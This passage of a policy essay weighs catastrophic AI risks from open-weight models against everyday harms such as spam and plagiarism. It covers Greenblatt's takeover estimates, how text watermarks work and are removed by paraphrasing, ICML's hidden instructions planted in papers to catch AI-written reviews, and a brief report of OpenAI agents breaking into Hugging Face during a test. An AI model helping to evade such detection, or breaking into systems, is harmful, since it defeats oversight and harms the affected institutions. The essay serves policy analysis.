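Advocates can also argue that some mistakes are irreversible. An email company can improve a bad spam filter within days, but nobody can recall published weights. Irreversibility matters even when the expected benefits of publishing seem to exceed the expected harms. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, publishing it would do $60 billion of net damage a year for five years. If it is safe, publishing it would bring $30 billion of net benefit a year over the same period. A year of testing would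 show whether the model is dangerous.

Publishing at once has an expected value of $60 billion, given an 80% chance of gaining $150 billion and a 20% chance of losing $300 billion. Waiting for the test gives up a year of benefits but avoids the damage, and is worth $96 billion. If the developer could withdraw the model after a bad first year, publishing at once would be worth $108 billion, more than waiting. So irreversibility can be a reason to delay a release that is worth making on average. This reason no longer applies if an equally capable open model is already available, since waiting then wouldn't prevent the damage. Some everyday harms are hard to reverse too. For example, a fifteen-year-old who has a chatbot write a year's essays can't easily make up the missed writing practice.

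Another reason to give catastrophic risks priority is that they are more neglected, and an extra hour of work usually achieves more on a problem that few people are working on. Email companies already fight spam because customers would leave a service that let it through, whereas no company loses customers by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. This supports the reply that advocates can leave spam to others, but it is a weaker reason to ignore cheating.

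### A rule for comparing policies

A simple rule combines these considerations. If *H* is the harm expected each year, *s* the share of it that a policy would prevent, and *c* the policy's yearly cost, then

*priority* = *H* × *s* / *c*

The result is the dollars of harm prevented per dollar of cost. For an uncertain disaster, *H* is the yearly chance multiplied by the damage. Neglect affects *s*, because a new policy prevents less when others have already done the easy work. The cost includes what people lose through the policy, such as the research and competition that open models make possible.

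The best-known estimate of *H* for spam comes from *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012). It puts the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, a more cautious figure than the $50 billion others often cited. Their list of costs, quoted in a New Statesman article also titled *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012), includes the time people waste on junk mail, the real messages they miss, and servers with more than five times the capacity that email would otherwise need. The estimate is ten years older than ChatGPT, so it describes spam before chatbots could write it.

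*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests valuing each pandemic death at $1 million to $10 million, which allows for the wider economic damage. At 30 million deaths, its figure for COVID-19, the harm totals $30 trillion to $300 trillion. The expected harm from open models would therefore equal spam's $20 billion cost if they raised the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.07 percentage points (one in 1,500) using the lower total, or 0.007 percentage points (one in 15,000) using the higher.

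The comparison overstates spam's relative harm in one way, because it counts the whole cost of spam but only the *added* risk from open models. If AI has made spam 10% more costly, the equivalent figure is $2 billion, and a tenth of the added chance would match it. But the comparison also counts the cost of spam only in the United States, while it counts deaths worldwide. Critics could also choose a larger everyday harm, such as scams, which the Consumer Federation of America says cost $119 billion. That would match an added chance of between 0.04% and 0.4%, though scammers might have taken most of that money without AI.

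The cost of cheating is harder to estimate. If chatbots cost each of ten million students $1,000 a year in future earnings by reducing what they learn, the loss would be $10 billion a year, half the cost of spam. But the $1,000 is only an illustration, and the real loss per student could be closer to $10.

### How much each policy would prevent

Even a severe harm is a poor target for policy if the policy can barely reduce it. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports that global email traffic fell by a third in 2009 after the takedown of one big spammer. The cost of spam probably fell by much less, because email providers already filtered out most spam before anyone saw it. Rao and Reiley warn that anti-spam proposals tend to overlook how well spammers adapt. A lasting 10% reduction in the cost of spam is therefore a more sensible assumption than a reduction of a third.

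Stopping spam sacrifices very little. Rao and Reiley estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, and that spam costs other people around $100 for every dollar it earns. Limits on open models would take away something that many people value, and would prevent little if they applied only to American companies, since people could download Chinese models instead.

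A third policy would reduce the same biological danger without restricting any model. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommends making these checks mandatory, because anyone with a digital design still needs DNA to make the physical agent. Leading suppliers were already screening orders voluntarily and wanted the law to set a minimum standard. As AI helps people design new proteins, screening software would also have to improve, for instance by predicting a protein's structure and comparing it with those of known harmful agents.

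The table applies the rule to four policies, counting worldwide and American limits on open models separately. It assumes that open models add 0.1% to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million. The shares and costs are invented to illustrate the rule. The ranges reflect the two values for a life.

| Policy | Share of harm prevented | Yearly cost | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
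| Measure against spam | 10% | $0.5 billion | $4 |
| Limits on open models in every country | 80% | $10 billion | $2.40 to $24 |
| Limits on open models in the United States only | 5% | $2 billion | $0.75 to $7.50 |
| Mandatory DNA screening | 60% | $1 billion | $18 to $180 |

On these numbers, the anti-spam measure has a higher return than even worldwide limits on open models if a life is valued at $1 million, but a lower return if it is valued at $10 million. If the added chance of a pandemic is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the returns on the other three policies fall by 90%, and the anti-spam measure has a higher return than both kinds of limit at either value. DNA screening has the highest return in most of these cases. It also makes limits less valuable because it leaves less risk for them to prevent. If screening has already removed 60% of the danger, the return on worldwide limits drops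 to between about $1 and $10.

### Ryan Greenblatt's argument

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discusses open models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons. He thinks the danger from these models is much greater than the harm from spam, but he still advises people who fear an AI takeover not to campaign against their release.

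His estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is equivalent to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion, or five to fifty times the cost of spam. He calculates that publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1%, compared with offering the same model in closed form, to offset that loss, and he doubts that it would. He would consider open release harmful if biological weapons and ordinary economic benefits were all that mattered.

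Greenblatt reaches a different overall conclusion because he is more worried about later, more powerful AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models let researchers outside the big companies fine-tune a model as they like, study it without its refusals, and examine its internals. They also show the public what AI can do, which he thinks makes a takeover, or a coup by people using AI, somewhat less likely. He concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths open models could cause.

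He does not recommend campaigning for open release either, because it would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks a campaign against it would start a damaging political fight with the many supporters of open models. Advocates can still say that they find a release unacceptably dangerous, or criticize a company that breaks its own safety commitments or misleads people about the risks.

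This argument depends mostly on his fear of takeover. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and 100,000 is one sixteen-thousandth of that. A year of open release would therefore save as many lives as it took if it reduced the later death toll by only 0.006%. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of 1.25%, which is a lot to expect from outside researchers working with open models.

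The argument also holds only if open models reduce the risk of takeover on balance. Greenblatt acknowledges that they help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If open models instead raised the later death toll by 0.006% on net, releasing them would kill about twice as many people as the biological risk alone. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so his conclusion depends on a judgment about whether open models raise or lower that toll.

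A commenter on Greenblatt's essay questioned the benefit to research, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could keep their most capable models private and publish only small ones with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt says that open release would be much less valuable if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He also says he would not think the deaths worth accepting if he trusted governments and companies to handle future risks well.

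He expects to oppose open release once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Even then, he is unsure that campaigning against it would be worthwhile, because he doubts many companies would want to publish such a model.

Advocates who share Greenblatt's estimates have a reason to work on neither spam nor open models. Scott Alexander's case for waiting leads to a similarly neutral position. Supporters of open models may be uncomfortable relying on Greenblatt, though, because he accepts that these models would cause deaths, which they usually dispute.

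### Guesses and the standard of evidence

Critics can object that all these probabilities are guesses. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that numerical estimates of existential risk suffer from scarce or unreliable data, and that such a complicated threat is hard to quantify. One of Greenblatt's readers thought his estimate of a 0.1% added chance was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of bioterrorists lowers the risk a good deal, but he doubted that anyone could rule out a few slightly competent attempts. He also feared that a well-publicized attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings do.

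Critics who would put spam first also rely on a probability, even if they never state it. They must think that the added chance of a pandemic is very small, or that limits on open models would do little to reduce it. Either view may be right, but it needs support, as Greenblatt's does.

Being unsure of the probability can also make the expected harm larger. Suppose someone thinks the added chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle figure, because the 1% possibility accounts for most of the sum. An advocate who knows less can therefore have a stronger case for action, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the method.

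The problem gets worse as the imagined disaster grows. A one in a million yearly chance of three billion deaths comes to 3,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $3 billion to $30 billion, about as much as spam costs. No experiment could distinguish one chance in a million from one in a billion. If advocates could multiply a huge harm by a tiny guessed probability, whoever described the worst disaster would set the priorities.

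Lawmakers can guard against this by asking for testable evidence about each step. For biological weapons, they can ask whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, how many people try to carry out attacks, and how often the attempts succeed. The trial with 153 novices tested laboratory help, but only for models from mid-2025. A takeover by superintelligent AI is much harder to break into testable steps, so estimates of that risk deserve less confidence.

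The evidence required for a policy should also depend on how much harm the policy would do if the fear behind it is wrong. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the biological risk by half or two thirds, even though determined users could teach the model some virology again. Few people would miss that knowledge, so modest evidence is enough to justify removing it. A ban on open models should require much better evidence because it would take useful tools from many people.

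### Small harms that add up

The rule counts harms separately, so it may leave out their combined effects. Kasirzadeh describes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the "decisive" version, a sudden event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In the "accumulative" version, smaller disruptions weaken institutions over many years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can do irreversible damage.

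She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

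One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread widely, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. She answers that this is a reason to watch for early warning signs, and proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

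Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to pay "equal attention" to how social harms build up into existential threats. This is narrower than asking for equal policy attention to every everyday harm, and she says that not all social risks have existential implications. Her scenario includes fake content that people can't tell from the real thing, but not student cheating or junk advertising. Critics who use her argument would have to show that spam or cheating does lasting damage to trust, learning or shared knowledge.

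Priorities might change considerably if junk content were shown to weaken trust in health advice. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, whatever its cause. If slightly lower trust raised the death toll by 1%, it would cause an average of 3,000 extra deaths a year. Valued at $1 million to $10 million per life, that loss would be $3 billion to $30 billion a year, comparable to the entire direct cost of spam.

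So far there is little evidence of such an effect. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text on new websites and the number of factual errors, though their study could have missed a modest one. The accumulative hypothesis is itself a claim about severe harm, and Kasirzadeh supports it mainly with a thought experiment and comparisons to other complex systems. A critic who wants controlled trials before worrying about pandemic risk from open models can't consistently accept this hypothesis on weaker evidence.

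### What does inconsistency prove?

Even if some advocates are inconsistent, open models may still be dangerous. Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't live up to it is a mistake philosophers call *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The father's habit doesn't make smoking any less unhealthy.

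Aikin argues that hypocrisy can still be relevant, because it gives listeners a reason to doubt that the speaker is sincere, and they have little reason to defer to an insincere authority. But the two cases must be similar. A father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 and stays up later himself is not being inconsistent, because adults need less sleep. The inconsistency must also be habitual and fairly recent, since people give in to temptation and change their minds. An advocate who warned about open models in 2023 and is neutral in 2026 may have reconsidered. In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, Lumer (2011) sums up the traditional view that pointing out an inconsistency is a legitimate way to ask someone to make their position coherent, but not a good argument against that position.

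Hypocrisy sometimes supports the hypocrite's case. Aikin's example is Al Gore, who campaigned against climate change while traveling by airplane. If even Gore could not avoid flying, society had probably developed few alternatives. Similarly, when safety researchers rely on open models while fearing their release, their reliance may show that closed companies give outsiders too little access.

The charge of bad faith most resembles the cases in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia, 2020). In one, from a television drama, a wedding planner refuses to serve a gay couple on religious grounds. A lawyer gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people, although Jesus condemned divorce and never mentioned homosexuality. Even if the planner promised to turn away divorced people too, the lawyer would still suspect that her real motive was prejudice. Similarly, if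 a company that sells closed models started campaigning against spam, critics could still suspect it of wanting to hurt its open competitors.

Barceló Aspeitia points out that a suspicion needs less evidence than a belief, and that its purpose is to prompt further inquiry. Suspicion is fair when someone treats similar cases differently for no apparent reason. Advocates' silence about spam hardly meets that standard, because the harm they fear is people dying. Silence about DNA screening would be stronger grounds for suspicion, because screening would prevent the same deaths without hurting anyone's competitors. Greenblatt passes this test, since he wants companies that publish models with this risk to campaign for better screening.

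The complaint about priorities can hold even if everyone is sincere. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, argues that asking "what about…?" can be reasonable if the neglected problem is worse than the one getting attention, or sufficiently similar to it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Owen Jones asked why governments did not treat climate change with the same urgency. He wanted them to do more about the climate without doing less about the virus. Critics can ask "what about spam?" in the same spirit if they can show that a measure against spam would prevent comparable harm for its cost.

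Even if an argument of this kind succeeds, it supports doing more about spam, not necessarily less about open models. Bowell describes a boy who refuses to tidy his room because his brother doesn't have to tidy his. The boy may be right that this is unfair, but his room still needs tidying. Critics who want advocates to stop targeting open models have to show that there isn't enough time or money for both. Advocates who dismiss spam because pandemics are worse make a related mistake, which Bowell calls the fallacy of relative privation. A cheap and effective measure against spam is worth having however bad pandemics are.

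Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, suggest that someone who asks "what about…?" may only want to know whether a discussion has covered everything relevant. A critic could ask a congressional committee about spam in this sense without accusing any advocate of anything. This seems the fairest way to complain about priorities, because a committee is responsible for the whole range of harms and a small campaign group is not. Casey and Aikin add that moral judgment involves more than ranking bad things, since people have to examine each one first. A group that studies only open models may be doing part of that examination.

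If advocates apply a double standard of evidence, they could fix it by demanding better studies of open models or by accepting weaker studies of spam. Consistency alone does not settle which standard to adopt. Aikin thinks a speaker's inconsistency can be a reason to suspect that they chose their evidence selectively. That suspicion is useful to a legislator who has no time to read the studies, but it matters much less once somebody has read them, as 1a3orn did with the citations on biological risk. The pandemic hackathon lacked a control group, which is a flaw whether or not its organizers also worked against spam.

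## What policies would reach spam and plagiarism?

The policies most likely to reduce spam and plagiarism apply where the text arrives, such as an inbox, an online shop, a journal or a classroom. Rules on model weights apply much earlier and would change little. If every open model disappeared, students could still get essays from ChatGPT, and spammers would pay slightly more to use closed models. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens (words or word fragments), generating a million 200-token emails with a closed model would cost $200.

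Watermarking AI text as the model writes it looks like an exception, since one rule for AI companies could help teachers detect plagiarism and search engines detect spam. It has made the most progress in law during 2026, but it works better against careless people than against those determined to avoid detection.

### How a text watermark works

Companies can mark a file with a signed note, but the note is lost when somebody copies the text into a new document. A statistical watermark survives copying because it is a pattern in the choice of words.

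A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a probability, and a random number usually settles the choice. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would do, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains. A watermark replaces the ordinary random number with one that the company can reconstruct later:

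1. The company creates a secret key.
2. Before each word, a program combines the key with the last few words to produce numbers that look random.
3. Those numbers give each plausible candidate a score, and the model tends to pick words with high scores.
4. To check a text, the company repeats the calculation and counts how often the writer used a word that the key favored.
5. It compares the count with what chance would produce.

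*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) describes a simpler method, the "green list", alongside Google's. The key might divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model then favors the "green" half. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, picks green words about half the time. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which belongs to the family of methods that Scott Aaronson started in 2022.

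Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* gives the example of a passage with eight interchangeable words, seven of which match the key, when chance would produce four on average. That is weak evidence, because a human writer would match at least seven of eight about 3.5% of the time. But if 70 words out of 80 matched, the chance of a coincidence would be less than one in 100 billion. Watermarks therefore work much better on long texts. They also work better on loose prose than on facts or computer code, where often only one word is right.

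Google DeepMind tested whether watermarks make writing worse, as some critics fear, by watermarking some of its Gemini chatbot's answers. Users rated them about as highly as the others. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. If companies leave anything shorter unmarked, they will miss most fake reviews and a good deal of spam email.

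### What defeats a watermark

When set to flag 1% of unmarked text, OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

The drop is steep because changing one word also spoils the check on the words after it. Suppose the key uses the two preceding words. A match then survives only if a word and the two before it are all unchanged. If somebody changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. A signal 42% as strong would cut detection from 80% to about 16%, close to what OpenAI found.

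However, editing hides a paragraph from a detector much better than it hides an essay. The signal's strength grows with the square root of the text's length, so a 2,000-token essay gives a signal about three times as strong as a 200-token passage does. If OpenAI's figures extend to longer texts in this way, its detector would still catch more than 90% of such essays after the same editing. To avoid detection, a student would have to rewrite far more or get another model to do it.

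A student can remove ChatGPT's watermark in about a minute by pasting the essay into a copy of Qwen on her laptop and asking for a paraphrase. The watermark is in ChatGPT's choice of words, and the paraphrase replaces them. The new text need not carry a watermark of its own, because the program that runs Qwen would have to add it when picking each word at random, and she controls that program. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the EU code suggested that developers of open models encode marks in the weights during training. Those marks would be harder to switch off, but users who can train refusals out of a model may be able to train out a watermark too.

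People hardly need open models to cheat, but they might need them to escape a watermark. This gives advocates of limits on weights a better argument about plagiarism than they had before 2026, though not yet a strong one, because closed companies' models also produce plenty of unmarked text. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only for users in the European Union (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Customers who use its programming interface can choose whether to mark text, and spammers presumably would not. Anthropic marks text worldwide, partly because it has no lasting way to limit marking to one region.

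Checking for watermarks is also awkward because each company has its own key, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used has to try several detectors. If ten companies' detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays, and their errors were independent, about 9.6% would be flagged at least once. Companies could avoid this on long essays by requiring much stronger evidence. Access to the detectors is also limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview open to educational organizations, regulators and the media, among others, while OpenAI is starting with researchers. Companies have good reason to limit access, since anyone with unlimited access could keep editing a text until it passed.

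Even a correct result may not show that a student cheated, because Claude's mark can appear on text that Claude translated or heavily edited for a person who had done the thinking. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that in academic publishing, even perfect detection may reveal little about how much a human author contributed. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says the technology is early and has significant limitations.

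The best argument for watermarks is that most spam and plagiarism comes from people trying to save time. Someone who publishes 10,000 junk pages may not bother to paraphrase them to remove the watermark. A search engine could use the watermark as one reason among several to rank a page lower. An honest site would lose some visitors if it were flagged by mistake, but a student could lose a degree if the same mistake were made in a misconduct hearing.

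### Email filters and limits on bulk posting

Email providers have the most experience of stopping machine-produced text, and much of what they do is check who sent a message, regardless of its wording. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF) and adds a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, ties these checks to the sender address the recipient sees and lets the domain owner specify what providers should do with mail that fails.

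In February 2024 Google and Yahoo made these authentication measures compulsory for bulk senders, which Google defines as anyone sending about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Bulk senders also have to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. This is good evidence that senders complied, but it doesn't measure spam directly, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly. Complaints then accumulate against that domain and damage its reputation, even if the spammer uses a chatbot to reword each message and get past filters that look for repeated text.

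Shops and publishers can limit volume instead. In September 2023 Amazon capped the number of new books an author could publish through its self-publishing service at three a day. This limit would affect hardly any human writers, but someone generating 100 books a day would need 34 accounts. The cap's effect depends on how hard it is to open those extra accounts, and Amazon has not shown how much junk it prevented.

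Search engines and streaming services can remove the reward for spam. Google's 2024 policy on "scaled content abuse" covers pages made in bulk to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Google said that this and related changes reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Outsiders cannot check that figure, but it is consistent with Graphite's suspicion that publishers stopped increasing their output of AI articles because the articles did badly in search. Deezer similarly refuses to count faked plays toward royalties.

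A small submission fee would also make it expensive to submit in bulk. At $1 a story, a writer who sends a magazine ten stories a year would pay $10, while someone who sends 1,000 would pay $1,000. But many good writers are poor or live in countries where paying is difficult, so a cap on submissions per person is usually fairer.

### Journals and universities

arXiv's restriction on review papers in computer science requires authors to show that a journal or conference has already accepted the paper after peer review. This stops people from posting a generated survey within hours of having the idea. But it also moves some of the reading to peer reviewers, who have the same problem. arXiv has not published evidence of the overall effect.

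Most journals rely on disclosure. They don't accept a chatbot as an author, and they require human authors to say how they used AI. These rules have been easy to ignore. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, two researchers in China, looked at about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed the use of AI. Some authors may have thought language editing didn't count, but 76 is far too low to reflect how many used AI.

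Rules work better when organizers can check them. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent out for review. Human readers would not see them, but a language model might follow them and put particular phrases in its review. The organizers rejected almost 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but whose reviews contained the phrases. The method works with both open and closed models, and a reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the phrases by chance. But now that reviewers know about the method, a careful cheater can remove the instructions before giving the paper to a model.

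A more lasting remedy for universities is assessment that students can't hand over to AI. In an experiment at the University of Reading, researchers submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers missed 94% of the AI-written answers and, on average, gave them better marks than real students received. The models were from 2023, so the problem has probably grown since.

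The University of Sydney now requires students to prove certain knowledge under supervision and generally lets them use AI for the rest of their assessment. The supervised part works regardless of which model a student has at home, as long as nobody brings one in. But if a course has 300 students and each takes a 20-minute oral exam, staff spend 100 hours examining. A timed exam also can't test whether a student can research a question for six weeks. Supervision clearly makes marks more trustworthy, but there is less evidence that it helps students learn more.

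### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the new laws. Article 50 requires companies that offer generative AI in Europe to make output, including text, that software can detect as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes a separate duty under the Act for those who publish the content. They must visibly label deepfakes, as well as text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

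Marking duties took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), but older systems received a transition period. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the date as December 2, which appears to be the end of that period. This delay was short compared with the one for high-risk systems, whose rules the EU postponed until December 2027 or August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments adopted in June, as mostly cosmetic and a way for Brussels to buy time.

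The EU AI Act reaches spam and plagiarism only indirectly. A student who hands in an essay is not publishing it to inform the public, so she has no duty to label it. The owner of a junk news site can avoid a label by having an editor review the articles and take responsibility for them. *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026) lists four ways publishers can qualify for an exemption. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out the odd result that a publisher can put out a fully AI-written article unlabeled while Claude may mark an email it only proofread. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect.

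Article 50 does not exempt open-source systems. A company that builds a public chatbot on Qwen has to mark its output, but someone running Qwen privately can leave the text unmarked because they offer nothing to the public. As of November 18, the Commission listed Meta and Mistral, which have both published open models, as signatories to the voluntary code, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or xAI. The law applies to those companies' services in Europe whether or not they sign.

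California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does nothing about essays or junk articles. It requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026. The Act addresses open models more directly than the European law does, by requiring developers who license a model to make licensees keep its marking ability. From January 2027, websites that host models for download also may not knowingly offer ones that don't mark their output.

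China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. AI services must add a visible label and hidden metadata. Social platforms must check for the metadata and warn readers, and people who post AI content must declare it. The labels could help readers recognize junk posts, but a student can delete one from an essay. A service may also omit the visible label at a user's request if it keeps records for six months. The rules apply only to services for the Chinese public, so text that an American generates with a downloaded Chinese model needs no label.

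American federal law mostly regulates how people use AI. The Federal Trade Commission has banned fake reviews, including those written by AI, since October 2024, and can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling came after New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, made with a closed product. The commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The CAN-SPAM Act requires commercial emails to identify the sender honestly and offer a way to unsubscribe.

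| Law | Spam | Plagiarism | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Partly, by marking text | Partly, by marking text | Covers public services built on them, but private users can avoid marks |
| California AI Transparency Act | No, because it omits text | No | Licensees must keep marks; download sites have duties from 2027 |
| China's labeling rules | Partly, through platforms | Slightly | Cover public services, not private copies |
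| US rule on fake reviews | Reviews only | No | Treated like any other tool |
| US ruling on AI voices | Phone calls only | No | Treated like any other tool |
| CAN-SPAM Act | Commercial email | No | Treated like any other tool |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | Covers sharers and platforms, not developers |

None of these laws makes it an offense to hand in a chatbot's essay, and there seems to be little reason for one to. Universities already have rules and penalties for this, but they lack reliable proof that a chatbot wrote a given essay.

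### Regulating use instead of models

The American laws come close to what Jeremy Howard has recommended. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal for the government to set and enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. Howard argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot ensure that nobody will misuse it. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse would be to deny people direct access, and a few companies would then hold the full version of a very powerful technology. Everyone else would have strong reasons to steal it, and companies or officials who controlled it might become more powerful than states.

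Howard would make people liable for the harm they do with a model. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, require safety checks in some cases, and protect dangerous equipment directly. He reasoned that if a benchtop DNA printer could make a pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

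Laws against sending spam or posting fake reviews largely address the harm, because they apply no matter what wrote the text. The FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, shows how much harder it is to hold the toolmaker responsible. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr for offering a feature that generated detailed customer reviews from very little information. In December 2025 it set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not justified the order and that the order burdened innovation, but the ban on posting fake reviews remained.

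Liability requires the government to find the culprit, so a spammer abroad with a false name has little to fear from the FTC. Rules on use therefore work best when a company such as Google or Amazon can enforce them on everyone who wants to reach its customers, or when a university can enforce them on its students.

Howard's argument is less convincing for the most dangerous models. He wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had them. The test was arguably a use, but a law covering only products and services would not have covered it. And if a terrorist used a model to start an epidemic, punishing the terrorist afterward would not undo the harm.

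### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on preparing society than on punishing misuse. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release.

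They compare such rules with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort required treaties, inspections and sometimes military force, but it was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that relied on keeping capable models scarce would need ever stricter controls, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them. They conclude that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to strengthen defenses.

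Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Society responded with better software, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. They admit that this was painful at first and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk again. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not an attacker used AI.

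The essay is about severe risks, but spam filters and supervised exams fit its definition of resilience well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the essay should have been clearer that resilience also matters for "more diffuse risks".

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments invest little in this, despite its usefulness, because it takes so much coordination. Legislators have to find money, agencies have to work together, and help has to reach thousands of local bodies. Decades of procedure have also given many people a chance to block action. A restriction on AI companies needs only the president's signature, and it is morally satisfying because it puts the burden on the companies that created the risk.

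This explanation fits cheating better than spam. A few email companies protect billions of inboxes at their own expense, but thousands of universities have to redesign their courses, usually without extra staff, and a federal order couldn't do that work for them. Another reason, which Kapoor and Narayanan don't give, is that politicians get little credit for preventing a problem.

By November they had joined Rishi Bommasani in starting a research organization, STABL, to work partly on resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Funding for resilience may be starting to grow. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the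 OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". A commitment doesn't guarantee that the money will be spent, and even a fund of that size can't give a university the authority to change its exams or an agency the power to set security standards.

### When defense is slow

Dario Amodei objects to relying on defense because, in biology, an attacker may move quickly while a vaccine takes years. The objection is strong because an epidemic grows during the delay. If infections double every five days, they multiply about a thousandfold in 50 days. The objection is weaker against measures that work beforehand, such as screening DNA orders, but those can fail, leaving only the slow defenses.

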